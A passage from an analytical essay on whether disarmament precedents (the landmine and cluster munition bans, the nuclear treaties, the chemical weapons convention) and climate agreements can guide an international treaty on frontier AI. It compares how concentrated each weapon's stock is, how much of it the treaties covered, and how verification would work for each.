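ICBL thinks that all non-parties together may hold fewer than 50 million landmines. Parties hold another 3.6 million awaiting destruction, nearly all of them Ukrainian. The parties' share is 7 per cent of a world total of roughly 54 million. Russia has about half of the total, and Russia and Pakistan together have about 61 per cent. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, is around 0.28, about half the figure for AI compute.

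The parties' share is small because they have destroyed more than 55 million mines, so that last figure doesn't show that the treaty missed nearly everything that mattered. When a disarmament treaty works, its members' share of the remaining weapons falls towards zero. Today's stocks are therefore a poor guide to how widely the weapon was spread when states banned it, and the comparison with AI needs the parties' share at that time.

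A rough reconstruction is possible. The mines that parties have destroyed and the mines they have left come to about 59 million. In 1999, ICBL's researchers put the stocks of all non-parties at about 160 million. On those figures, coverage was

59 ÷ (59 + 160) ≈ 27 per cent.

However, 110 million of the 160 million was an estimate for China alone, and in 2014 China told the researchers that it had fewer than 5 million. If that was already true in 1999, non-parties held about 55 million, and coverage was

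59 ÷ (59 + 55) ≈ 52 per cent.

The second figure is probably closer because it uses China's own count, but ICBL does not know how China counted. China may have counted a container that scatters dozens of small mines as one mine. Both results are also a little low, because some states that were outside the treaty in 1999 joined later and so appear in both parts of the sum.

The same correction, a new figure for China, accounts for nearly all of the apparent fall in non-parties' stocks from 160 million to under 50 million since 1999. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the ban influenced countries outside it.

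A treaty without the United States and China could cover at most 18 per cent of AI compute. The mine ban covered a larger share of the world's landmines on either estimate, but on the lower one the difference is only nine percentage points. In the treaty's early years, its supporters believed that China alone had twice as many mines as the parties would go on to destroy, and they went ahead anyway. The contrast with AI is therefore much sharper in the number of states involved (about 126 had mines) than in the share of the stock. Anyone who rejects the comparison because landmines were widely spread should specify which measure they are using.

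### Cluster munitions

The cluster munition ban has fewer parties than the landmine ban. Mines Action Canada (2026), reporting the findings of *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, counts 112 parties and lists 18 states that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. None of the 18 is a party, which is to be expected because parties may not make the weapon. The parties include several former makers, such as Britain, France and Germany.

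Forty-two parties to the convention have destroyed all the cluster munitions they declared, about 1.5 million in total. Dozens of members therefore had the weapon before they renounced it, as with landmines. Nobody can calculate the convention's coverage from this, because states outside it have no duty to declare what they hold.

Production of cluster munitions outside the convention appears more active than production of mines. The Monitor found evidence of new production in China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea during the latest reporting period. Poland and Romania belong to NATO and the European Union, where most other members have joined the ban.

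Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions in that period, and none of them is a party to the convention. The researchers have never confirmed a case of a party using, making or transferring the weapon after joining, although they are still looking into reports of use in Mali, which is a party. This is a strong record of compliance but weaker evidence that the convention restrained anyone, because a government that expected to need cluster munitions had good reason not to sign.

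Thailand belongs to the mine treaty but not to the cluster convention. During its border conflict with Cambodia in 2025, it accused Cambodia, also a party to the mine treaty, of laying antipersonnel mines. Later that year, Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia. Its legal commitment may explain why it treated the two weapons differently, or it may have joined only the treaty that required it to give up little.

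### Why a partial ban can still help

A landmine harms people where it was laid, so the treaty can do good without a minimum number of members. When Oman finished clearing its mined land in early 2025, people there became safer regardless of how many mines Russia had in storage. If forty countries each lose fifty people a year to old mines, and ten of them clear their land, that prevents five hundred casualties a year even if the other thirty do nothing.

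Clearance is slow but it does happen. Parties released about 1,115 square kilometres of suspect land in 2024 and destroyed more than 105,000 mines, according to ICBL. Investigation found no mines on nearly 80 per cent of that land, but its release still matters to farmers who had been afraid to plough it. In 2025, clearance teams destroyed another 115,000 antipersonnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Of the 32 parties that still have a clearance deadline, 26 have been working for twenty years or more.

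These gains depend partly on states outside the treaty. In 2024 the United States was one of the three largest donors to mine action, along with Germany and the European Union. Its freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted clearance of cluster munition remnants in several regions. Non-parties also caused some of the harm within member states. Ukraine's membership did not protect its people from the mines Russia laid across large areas of the country. In 2024 Ukraine had 293 recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives.

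Armed groups are a further problem because they are not parties to the treaty. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, they used antipersonnel mines in ten countries that belong to it, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. Improvised mines caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties recorded for 2024, more than any other type, while factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540. Closing factories has probably pushed some fighters to make their own mines, though many would have done so anyway because homemade mines are cheap.

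Cluster munitions fit the local argument less well. Researchers recorded 1,063 casualties in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the total, and submunitions left in the ground caused the other 117. A government that renounces cluster munitions therefore mainly protects the people it might have bombed, while its own citizens still depend on the choices of its enemies. The ban can still save lives without the great powers, because each renunciation reduces the possible harm. Clearing leftover submunitions, however, works just as mine clearance does. Laos, which has the most of them, accounted for most of the land that parties to the convention released in 2025.

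### American policy, 1992 to 2026

Supporters also claim that the two bans changed how non-parties behave. American policy is a good test of this because the US government publishes much of it and has changed it often.

The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty. In 1997 President Clinton declined to sign, largely because the other governments would not make an exception for the defence of South Korea. Clinton later set 2006 as a target for joining if the Pentagon could find alternatives, but George W. Bush dropped the target in 2004.

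Barack Obama moved American policy much closer to the treaty. In June 2014 the administration ended the production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines and, as Just Security reported at the time, promised to look for a way to join eventually. Three months later it ruled out using them outside the Korean Peninsula. In January 2020 the Trump administration undid most of this. Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* explains that American commanders could use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, anywhere in the world. Joe Biden restored the Korea-only rule in June 2022 and promised not to transfer mines to anyone outside that setting.

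Biden then broke the promise in November and December 2024, when his administration announced two shipments of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had asked for them. It did not disclose the types or quantities. The State Department confirmed that the United States had never given Ukraine such mines before, though it had supplied anti-tank mines for some time. Until then, ICBL had not conclusively documented any transfer of antipersonnel mines between states since it began its annual reports in 1999.

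The latest reversal came on 2 December 2025, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in a memo that President Trump had rescinded Biden's policy. Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier" that lets an army delay an enemy using fewer soldiers and less ammunition. The memo gave officials 90 days to recommend a replacement policy, whose aims would include ending geographic limits, according to Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The Quaker lobby group FCNL concludes that the United States now has no ban on using antipersonnel mines. It is unclear whether Trump has continued the shipments to Ukraine, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

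Cluster munitions have followed a similar path. American forces almost stopped using them after 2003, but in July 2023 Biden agreed to send them to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary artillery shells. In September 2025 the Pentagon hired an Israeli manufacturer to make new ones for American forces. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped, so the American order restarted production in another country that has not joined the ban. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* also reports evidence that the United States intends to resume making them at home, as well as unconfirmed allegations of recent American use.

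### Stigma or limited military value?

The political scientist Richard Price argued in 1998 that campaigners had stigmatized mines by linking them to the older rule against weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. In his view, armies now had to explain why they needed mines, and critics no longer had to prove that mines were unacceptable. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* later extended the argument to states that had not joined the mine ban treaty. It argues that the treaty created expectations that even the United States had to respond to, so it adjusted its policy and felt obliged to explain its exceptions.

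The best evidence is the near-disappearance of the mine trade, which ICBL attributes to the campaign and to the stigma that the treaty created. But by ICBL's own account, transfers had largely stopped by the mid-1990s, before there was a treaty. The American moratorium dates from the same month in which six organisations founded ICBL, so the coalition can hardly have caused it. Public revulsion at mines may well have ended the trade, but the treaty at most kept it from coming back. The trade also did not stop completely. Deminers in Afghanistan found hundreds of Iranian mines with date stamps from 1999 and 2000, although Iran claimed to have stopped exporting in 1997. In 2025 Iran's defence ministry was advertising two types of mine for sale.

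The way governments talk about mines is also evidence of stigma, because they would not bother to deny or excuse a weapon that carried no shame. Cambodia denied Thailand's accusations. Ukraine has told the other parties in capital letters that it does not produce antipersonnel mines, while Ukrainian volunteers have been raising money on social media for thousands of 3D-printed ones. Biden's officials called the shipments to Ukraine a "limited exception". But denials and excuses are easy to make, and the stigma did not stop the shipments.

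The rival explanation is that armies gave up mines because they no longer needed them much. Some of the best support for it comes from the armed forces of states that have since left the treaty. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, opposed withdrawal, arguing that the army had more effective modern weapons, that mines do little against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up many soldiers in peacetime. Estonia's commander reached a similar conclusion that December. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. States outside the treaty also regularly destroy old mines when they clear out obsolete ammunition, so armies can discard mines without any stigma against them.

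Both explanations predict that states will abandon a weapon of little use, so only cases in which a government thought mines were valuable can help distinguish between them. In each of the following cases, military need prevailed. The United States never gave up its Korean exception, even under the presidents most sympathetic to the treaty. It kept an export moratorium for 32 years, then dropped it to help Ukraine against Russian assaults. Russia has kept designing new mines, including one that detects footsteps with a seismic sensor. South Korea reported no production for several years, but it now has an artillery-delivered mine in early development and plans to mass-produce it from 2030.

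Yet military value does not explain the American record either. The policy loosened in 2020, tightened in 2022 and loosened again in 2025, which matches changes in the presidency better than changes in the usefulness of mines on the battlefield. Democratic presidents accepted most of the treaty's restrictions without joining it, and Trump removed them each time. This suggests that stigma influenced some governments, mainly ones that already cared about the norm and gave up little by following it. But one election can undo this influence, and it would presumably be weaker still on states that expect AI to bring them large military and economic gains.

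### When members want the weapon back

No state had left either treaty until March 2025, when Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition convention took effect. Later that month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty, because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed in April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

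The mine treaty had 166 members after the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. The five withdrawals and Lebanon's accession brought the total to 162. The five were only about 3 per cent of the members, but they include two former producers, Finland and Poland, and Finland had kept more mines for training than any other party. No comparable owner of mines has joined in their place. The Marshall Islands and Tonga say they have none.

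The departing states plan to acquire mines in large numbers. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, warns that the Finnish purchase would endanger civilians. Euronews reports in *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) that Poland and Finland together plan to make millions. Lithuania has also said it will produce them. If all three go ahead, the number of producing states will rise from twelve to at least fifteen. Even five million new mines would be less than a tenth of the number parties have destroyed since the treaty began, so most of the disarmament would remain in place.

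The timing of the withdrawals has both a legal and a military explanation. A state must give six months' notice to leave the mine treaty, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Finland's prime minister acknowledged that the country faced no immediate military threat. Under these rules, that was a reason to leave at once, because Finland could not leave during a war.

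Ukraine waited until 18 July 2025, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, to tell the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war. It relied on the rule about a fundamental change of circumstances, which Finke expects members of an AI agreement to invoke if an outsider gets ahead of them. Ukraine argued that it had joined the treaty relying on a 1994 memorandum in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. ICBL replies that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", including war, and that Ukraine knew this when it ratified. The other parties also rejected the suspension, and affirmed in the final report of their next meeting that the treaty does not allow one. These objections have not stopped Ukraine from using antipersonnel mines, according to research for *Landmine Monitor 2026* reported in ABC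 News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

That edition of the Monitor, published on 24 November 2026, counts 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, a tenth more than the year before. Civilians made up 84 per cent of them. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use is certainly to blame in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines and where 1,891 people were killed or hurt. Syria had another 1,602 casualties, mostly because people were returning to homes among old explosives after the Assad government fell. Together, these two non-parties accounted for half of the world's casualties. The European withdrawals cannot have contributed, since the first took effect only in the last week of 2025.

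The withdrawals show how much members' restraint can depend on a particular non-party. All five states border Russia, which has about half of the world's antipersonnel mines and has used them heavily in Ukraine. A large non-party leaves its own weapons unregulated, and it can also frighten members into taking theirs back, an effect that coverage does not capture. Members can react this way without being sure that the weapon works. Latvia's commander had argued against withdrawal about seventeen months before the country gave notice, and Estonia's had seen no need for it only six months before Estonia did. Both governments left anyway to keep the option open.

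Fear of a non-party does not always lead a state to withdraw. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the mine treaty and, with other states, objected to the withdrawals. Lebanon joined the treaty while the five were leaving, although its only neighbours, Israel and Syria, are not parties.

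## What do nuclear weapons show, where two states also hold most of the stock?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and two of them have nearly all the warheads, whereas about 126 states have owned antipersonnel mines. The objection that too many states had the weapon for it to be comparable to frontier AI therefore doesn't apply to nuclear weapons. Browne and Miotti both rely on nuclear precedents rather than on landmines.

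### Who has the warheads

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count for the Federation of American Scientists that now extends to 2026, divides the same total as follows.

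| State | Warheads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 44.5% |
| United States | 5,042 | 41.4% |
| China | 620 | 5.1% |
| France | 370 | 3.0% |
| Britain | 225 | 1.8% |
| India | 190 | 1.6% |
| Pakistan | 170 | 1.4% |
| Israel | 90 | 0.7% |
| North Korea | 60 | 0.5% |

Russia has an estimated 5,420 of the world's 12,187 nuclear warheads and the United States has 5,042, which together make up about 86 per cent. Excluding the retired warheads that both countries are slowly dismantling, their share is 83 per cent. Most governments keep their numbers secret, but errors in the estimates for smaller arsenals would change the share little. If China had twice as many warheads as estimated, Russia and the United States would still hold 82 per cent.

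That is also the American and Chinese share of AI compute by location. A treaty without Russia and the United States could cover at most 14 per cent of the world's warheads, compared with 18 per cent in the AI case. Concentration in two states therefore does not set AI apart from every disarmament case.

Russia and the United States have arsenals of nearly equal size, while China is far behind the United States in compute, so the Herfindahl index of concentration is lower for warheads (0.37) than for compute (0.53). The two states that lead in compute, the United States and China, together have only 46 per cent of the warheads.

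Governments have written nuclear treaties with these two holders, without them, and for them alone.

### A ban without any nuclear-armed state

In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, according to a Japanese campaigner's newsletter (Kawasaki 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). The treaty bans its parties from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021. By the time its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

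The nuclear weapons ban treaty covers no warheads. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists all nine nuclear-armed states as outside the treaty, along with the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American weapons for their defence. The hundred or so American bombs in Europe are also in countries that have not joined. South Africa, which presided over the review conference, once had a small arsenal but dismantled it decades before the treaty existed.

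Almost all parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The ban adds some duties, such as refusing to host another state's weapons, but it hardly changes what its members have. This makes it the disarmament treaty most like a frontier AI treaty among states with no frontier AI. Its parties had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so if it has restrained the nuclear-armed states at all, it has done so through reputation, money or law.

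#### What supporters say it has achieved

Supporters accept that the ban does not directly remove any warheads. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* says the ban can help delegitimise the weapons and strengthen the norm against their use.

For a while, their most measurable evidence was financial. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, and the Dutch peace group PAX count the banks, pension funds and other institutions with significant stakes in companies that make nuclear weapons. Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, written for ICAN, reported that the number had fallen by a quarter since the treaty took effect, to 260. *Risky Business*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the same decline as a fall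 from 287 to 260, or just 9 per cent. A fall of a quarter would have started from about 347, so the two reports must use different starting counts.

The next count, by ICAN and PAX, rose to 301 institutions with such ties between January 2023 and September 2025, according to BankTrack's *Investing in the Arms Race* (2026). The Standard's *Investments in nuclear weapons production surge study* calls this a reversal of years of decline. The report itself, Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Investing in the Arms Race*, values the investors' shares and bonds at more than $709 billion, over $195 billion more than in the previous analysis. Some of this increase of about 38 per cent may come from rising share prices rather than new purchases.

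The number of investors is now above NTI's starting figure but still below the one that Muñoz's percentage implies. It rose by about 16 per cent from one edition of the report to the next, while the treaty was in force and gaining members. If campaigners were right to count the earlier fall as evidence for the treaty, the rise has to count against it. A simpler explanation for both changes is that many investors have followed the profits as governments have ordered more weapons.

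Some financial institutions refuse this business. Altiorem's *moving away from mass destruction* summarises a study of 109 that have public policies on excluding nuclear weapon producers. The treaty gives such institutions a legal standard to cite, but a list of policies does not show how many would have adopted the same policy without it.

Evidence about opinion on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) mostly concerns governments. *The number of nuclear weapons ready for use continues to increase* (2025), from Norwegian People's Aid's Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, classifies 70 per cent of UN members as supporters, and their governments represent 80 per cent of the people who live in states without nuclear weapons. Those governments don't speak for every citizen, and most of them opposed nuclear weapons before the treaty was adopted in 2017. Resistance is strongest in Europe,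 where 33 of 47 states oppose the treaty, according to the Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*. Many of these are American allies, whose governments could press Washington most effectively if they changed their minds.

The parties have made more progress on matters that don't depend on the nuclear-armed states. At the end of the review conference they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but left its long-term funding unresolved, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They also adopted a declaration calling nuclear deterrence a "fallacy", as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports.

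#### What critics reply

On the day in 2017 that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was put to a vote, the United States, Britain and France announced in a joint statement that they never intended to join. They argued that a ban could not eliminate a single weapon while it ignored the security fears behind deterrence. Other critics add that campaigners can put pressure on a bank in Amsterdam or a parliament in Oslo, but not on the governments of Russia, China or North Korea over their arsenals. These critics conclude that the treaty could weaken the Western deterrent without affecting those three states.

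So far, the critics' prediction about weapons has held. Kristensen and Korda find that all nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their arsenals in 2025, and that the number of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 to about 9,745. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Supporters can fairly answer that five years is a short time for a norm to develop, and that nobody knows how many warheads there would be without the treaty. But no nuclear-armed state has yet made a change to its forces that anyone can trace to the ban. The landmine ban has a stronger record, since several American presidents adopted part of it as policy.

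### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty came about

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has a very different history. The idea came from Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and began pressing for an agreement against their spread in 1958. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. From 1962, the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament held talks in Geneva. It had eight non-aligned members and five from each Cold War alliance, although France refused to take its seat. American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee.

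The text itself was mostly an American and Soviet product, and took about three years.

1. In August 1965 the United States presented a draft treaty, and the Soviet Union presented its own a month later. They disagreed about a NATO plan for a jointly owned nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons.
2. By the end of 1966 the two had found a compromise. Nuclear-armed states would not transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Washington gave up the fleet but could keep its own bombs, under American control, on allied soil.
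3. On 24 August 1967 each government submitted a separate draft with the same wording. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.
4. On 18 January 1968 they submitted matching drafts again, now with the inspection article and several concessions to other states.
5. On 11 March 1968 they replaced these with a single joint draft. After further changes, the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

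#### The bargain and what other states changed

States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed states promised to work towards disarmament. SIPRI's director calls the exchange of non-acquisition for disarmament the "grand bargain at the heart of the treaty".

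States outside the two blocs were largely responsible for the treaty's disarmament commitment. In 1965 the disarmament committee's eight non-aligned members asked for an "acceptable balance" between the duties of states with nuclear weapons and those without. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which creates no duty. Mexico proposed an article on it, and the final treaty obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

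Mexico also helped strengthen the promises on peaceful technology and won recognition of regional nuclear-free zones, a year after it hosted the signing of a treaty creating one for Latin America. Italy, which did not want to bind itself for ever, obtained an initial term of 25 years. Sweden pushed for regular review conferences. West Germany and its neighbours, which already had a joint inspection system, secured the right to deal with the Agency as a group.

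The eight non-aligned states that took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to get a timetable for disarmament or a binding promise of protection against nuclear attack. India, one of the eight, refused to sign. The treaty's disarmament duty has proved weak in practice. In May 2026 a review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, and the lack of disarmament remains a central complaint of states without nuclear weapons.

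These states could extract concessions because the treaty depended on their signatures. Several had the industry to build a bomb, and Sweden had done research towards one. Beyond the few states that had warheads, many others could have made them, and Washington and Moscow wanted those others to give up that option. Middle powers would have similar leverage over an AI treaty only if the United States and China feared that these powers might build frontier AI themselves, or needed something else from them.

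#### Why France and China could stay out until 1992

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it, and it did so in March 1970. France and China did not join until 1992.

The absence of France and China from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did little damage at first because it required little of states that already had nuclear weapons. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. France had done so in 1960 and China in 1964, so both could have joined at any time without giving up a warhead. In 1968 each had only a few dozen warheads, while the superpowers had tens of thousands.

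France promised to behave as if it had signed the treaty, although it did not consider the treaty a substitute for disarmament. China, which did not hold its seat at the United Nations until 1971, denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep a monopoly. China's absence did more harm, because China had not promised to withhold help from other states. By 1983 American officials had concluded that China was helping Pakistan develop a nuclear weapon.

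The treaty now has 191 parties. According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states down, but it did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. The first three never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Together, the four have 510 warheads, or 4 per cent of the world total.

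The Non-Proliferation Treaty regulates the acquisition of nuclear weapons by new states, and its coverage is high by that measure because nearly every state that could have acquired them joined. Its parties also have 96 per cent of all warheads, but that share does not measure the treaty's success, since the treaty allows five of them to keep their weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers supporters of an AI treaty encouragement, because states without nuclear weapons started the process and improved the result. It is also a warning, because the superpowers wrote most of the treaty rather than joining one that others had written. They did so because both wanted fewer nuclear rivals, even in the middle of the Cold War. The concentration figures don't show whether Washington and Beijing have a similar common interest in AI.

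### Limits between the two holders

The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own arsenals without asking other states to sign. The first of these agreements, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers in 1972. SALT II followed in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never approved the treaty. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers.

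The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell by 83 per cent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 in 2026. Bilateral agreements suited this reduction because a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union could cover more than 98 per cent of the world total at the peak, when Britain, France, China and Israel together had only about a thousand warheads.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the agreements caused, but they probably did more to keep the reductions predictable than to bring them about. Kristensen and colleagues caution that governments often credit arms control agreements, including recent ones, although the great majority of the reduction took place in the 1990s. The total stockpile kept growing for fourteen years after SALT I, which capped launchers but let each side put more warheads on every missile. START I did require deep cuts, but many of the weapons that disappeared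 in the 1990s were short-range ones, which the American and Soviet presidents withdrew without a treaty, through matching announcements in 1991. The end of the Cold War made both START I and the announcements possible.

Under New START, the United States and Russia maintained this predictability by exchanging data on their forces, announcing movements of missiles and bombers, and admitting inspectors to their bases. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The limits held for about three years after the suspension, mostly because each side wanted the other to keep to them and could monitor the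 other's forces by satellite.

#### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the long-range nuclear forces of the United States or Russia. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to observe the limits informally for another year. Russia's foreign minister announced that Russia would stay within them anyway, as long as the United States did.

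The United States and Russia both have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both countries loaded every missile and bomber to the maximum, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though this is unlikely to happen overnight.

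American officials want a new treaty to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons, which New START left out. NTI notes that China has never been party to an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms. China argues that Russia and the United States should cut first because they have far more weapons. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the presidents of the three countries agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable for the dialogue.

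There were small signs that China's position might be shifting. Xi Jinping's published remarks left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. Trump told an interviewer that China would stop building weapons if the United States cut 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

China holds only 5 per cent of the world's warheads, but the growth of its arsenal has become one of the main American objections to another treaty with Russia alone. Two states can therefore find it harder to agree long before a third catches up, if they believe that it might.

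### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons were even more concentrated than nuclear ones. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together 94 per cent of the total, so the convention could have covered very little of the declared stock without them.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their own agreement on chemical weapons before the global treaty was finished. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making the weapons and to reduce each side's stock to 5,000 tonnes, with inspectors to confirm it. The agreement never took effect, but it removed a major obstacle to the negotiations in Geneva, where some forty governments had been working on a global ban for years. The United States had wanted to keep a small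 reserve of chemical weapons until every state capable of making them had joined, but dropped this demand in 1991. The convention opened for signature in January 1993.

The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 parties. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, and both finished years late. These dates cover only the stocks that governments declared. Syria hid part of its stock after joining in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons.

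Chemical weapons are the clearest case of a concentrated weapon that a global treaty almost eliminated. The two main holders, the United States and the Soviet Union, took part from the beginning, and by 1990 both had come to see their stocks as more of a burden than an asset. The US Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985. Having most of the weapons in two countries made destroying them simpler, but it was not the reason the two countries disarmed.

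### Where the match with AI fails

Nuclear and chemical weapons belonged to governments, so a president who agreed to scrap missiles was giving up state property that no customers depended on. By contrast, companies build nearly all frontier AI, own most of the chips, and sell access to businesses, hospitals and foreign governments.

Governments can restrict AI even when it is privately owned. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The episode suggests that Washington could enforce a treaty on its own developers, but that doing so, unlike retiring a warhead, would hurt many people who have nothing to do with the danger.

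The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private industry. Its inspectors visit commercial plants that handle chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and the companies tolerate the visits. But a pesticide maker loses little by agreeing not to make nerve gas, while a leading AI company under a similar agreement would have to stop making its main product, or at least stop improving it.

AI is also harder to count than nuclear weapons. New START set limits on missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large, few in number and often visible to satellites, and inspectors could check the warheads on a sample of missiles. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours. Amir writes in the Institute's article that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. Large data centres and their power supplies are closer to the nuclear case because they are hard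 to hide, but inspectors would need to know what the chips inside were doing as well as how many there were.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on a fairly clear line between civilian and military uses. Nuclear power stations normally run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, so inspectors can track the material and notice if some goes missing. Frontier AI has no comparable line, because the same model may help one customer design a drug and another break into a computer network.

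A limit on frontier AI would also go out of date faster than one on warheads. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads remained meaningful for fifteen years because warheads changed slowly and neither side needed more of them to deter the other. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, there will be nearly sixteen times as much in three years, and better training methods will get more out of each chip. Negotiators would have to revise an AI limit far more often than New START's, or set it so low that progress elsewhere could not quickly make it irrelevant.

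## What does climate policy show, where two states emit under half the total?

China and the United States together produce about 45 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A climate agreement among all other states could therefore cover more than half of these emissions, whereas an AI treaty among the same states would cover at most 18 per cent of the world's compute.

Climate agreements are not disarmament treaties. They limit emissions without banning them, because governments want to keep the electricity and transport that fossil fuels provide. They still come up in arguments about AI treaties because other states went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to join, and with the Paris Agreement after it left. In June 2026 China's environment minister said that even with some countries absent, climate talks "will not stop, or even slow down", according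 to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026).

### Shares in 1997 and now

| Measure | United States | China | Two-state share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil carbon dioxide, 1997 | about 23% | about 14% | about 37% |
| Fossil carbon dioxide, 2024 | 12.7% | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| All greenhouse gases, 2025 | 11.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% |

The 2024 figures come from The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026). The 2025 figures, which Argus Media takes from a European Commission database, also include gases such as methane.

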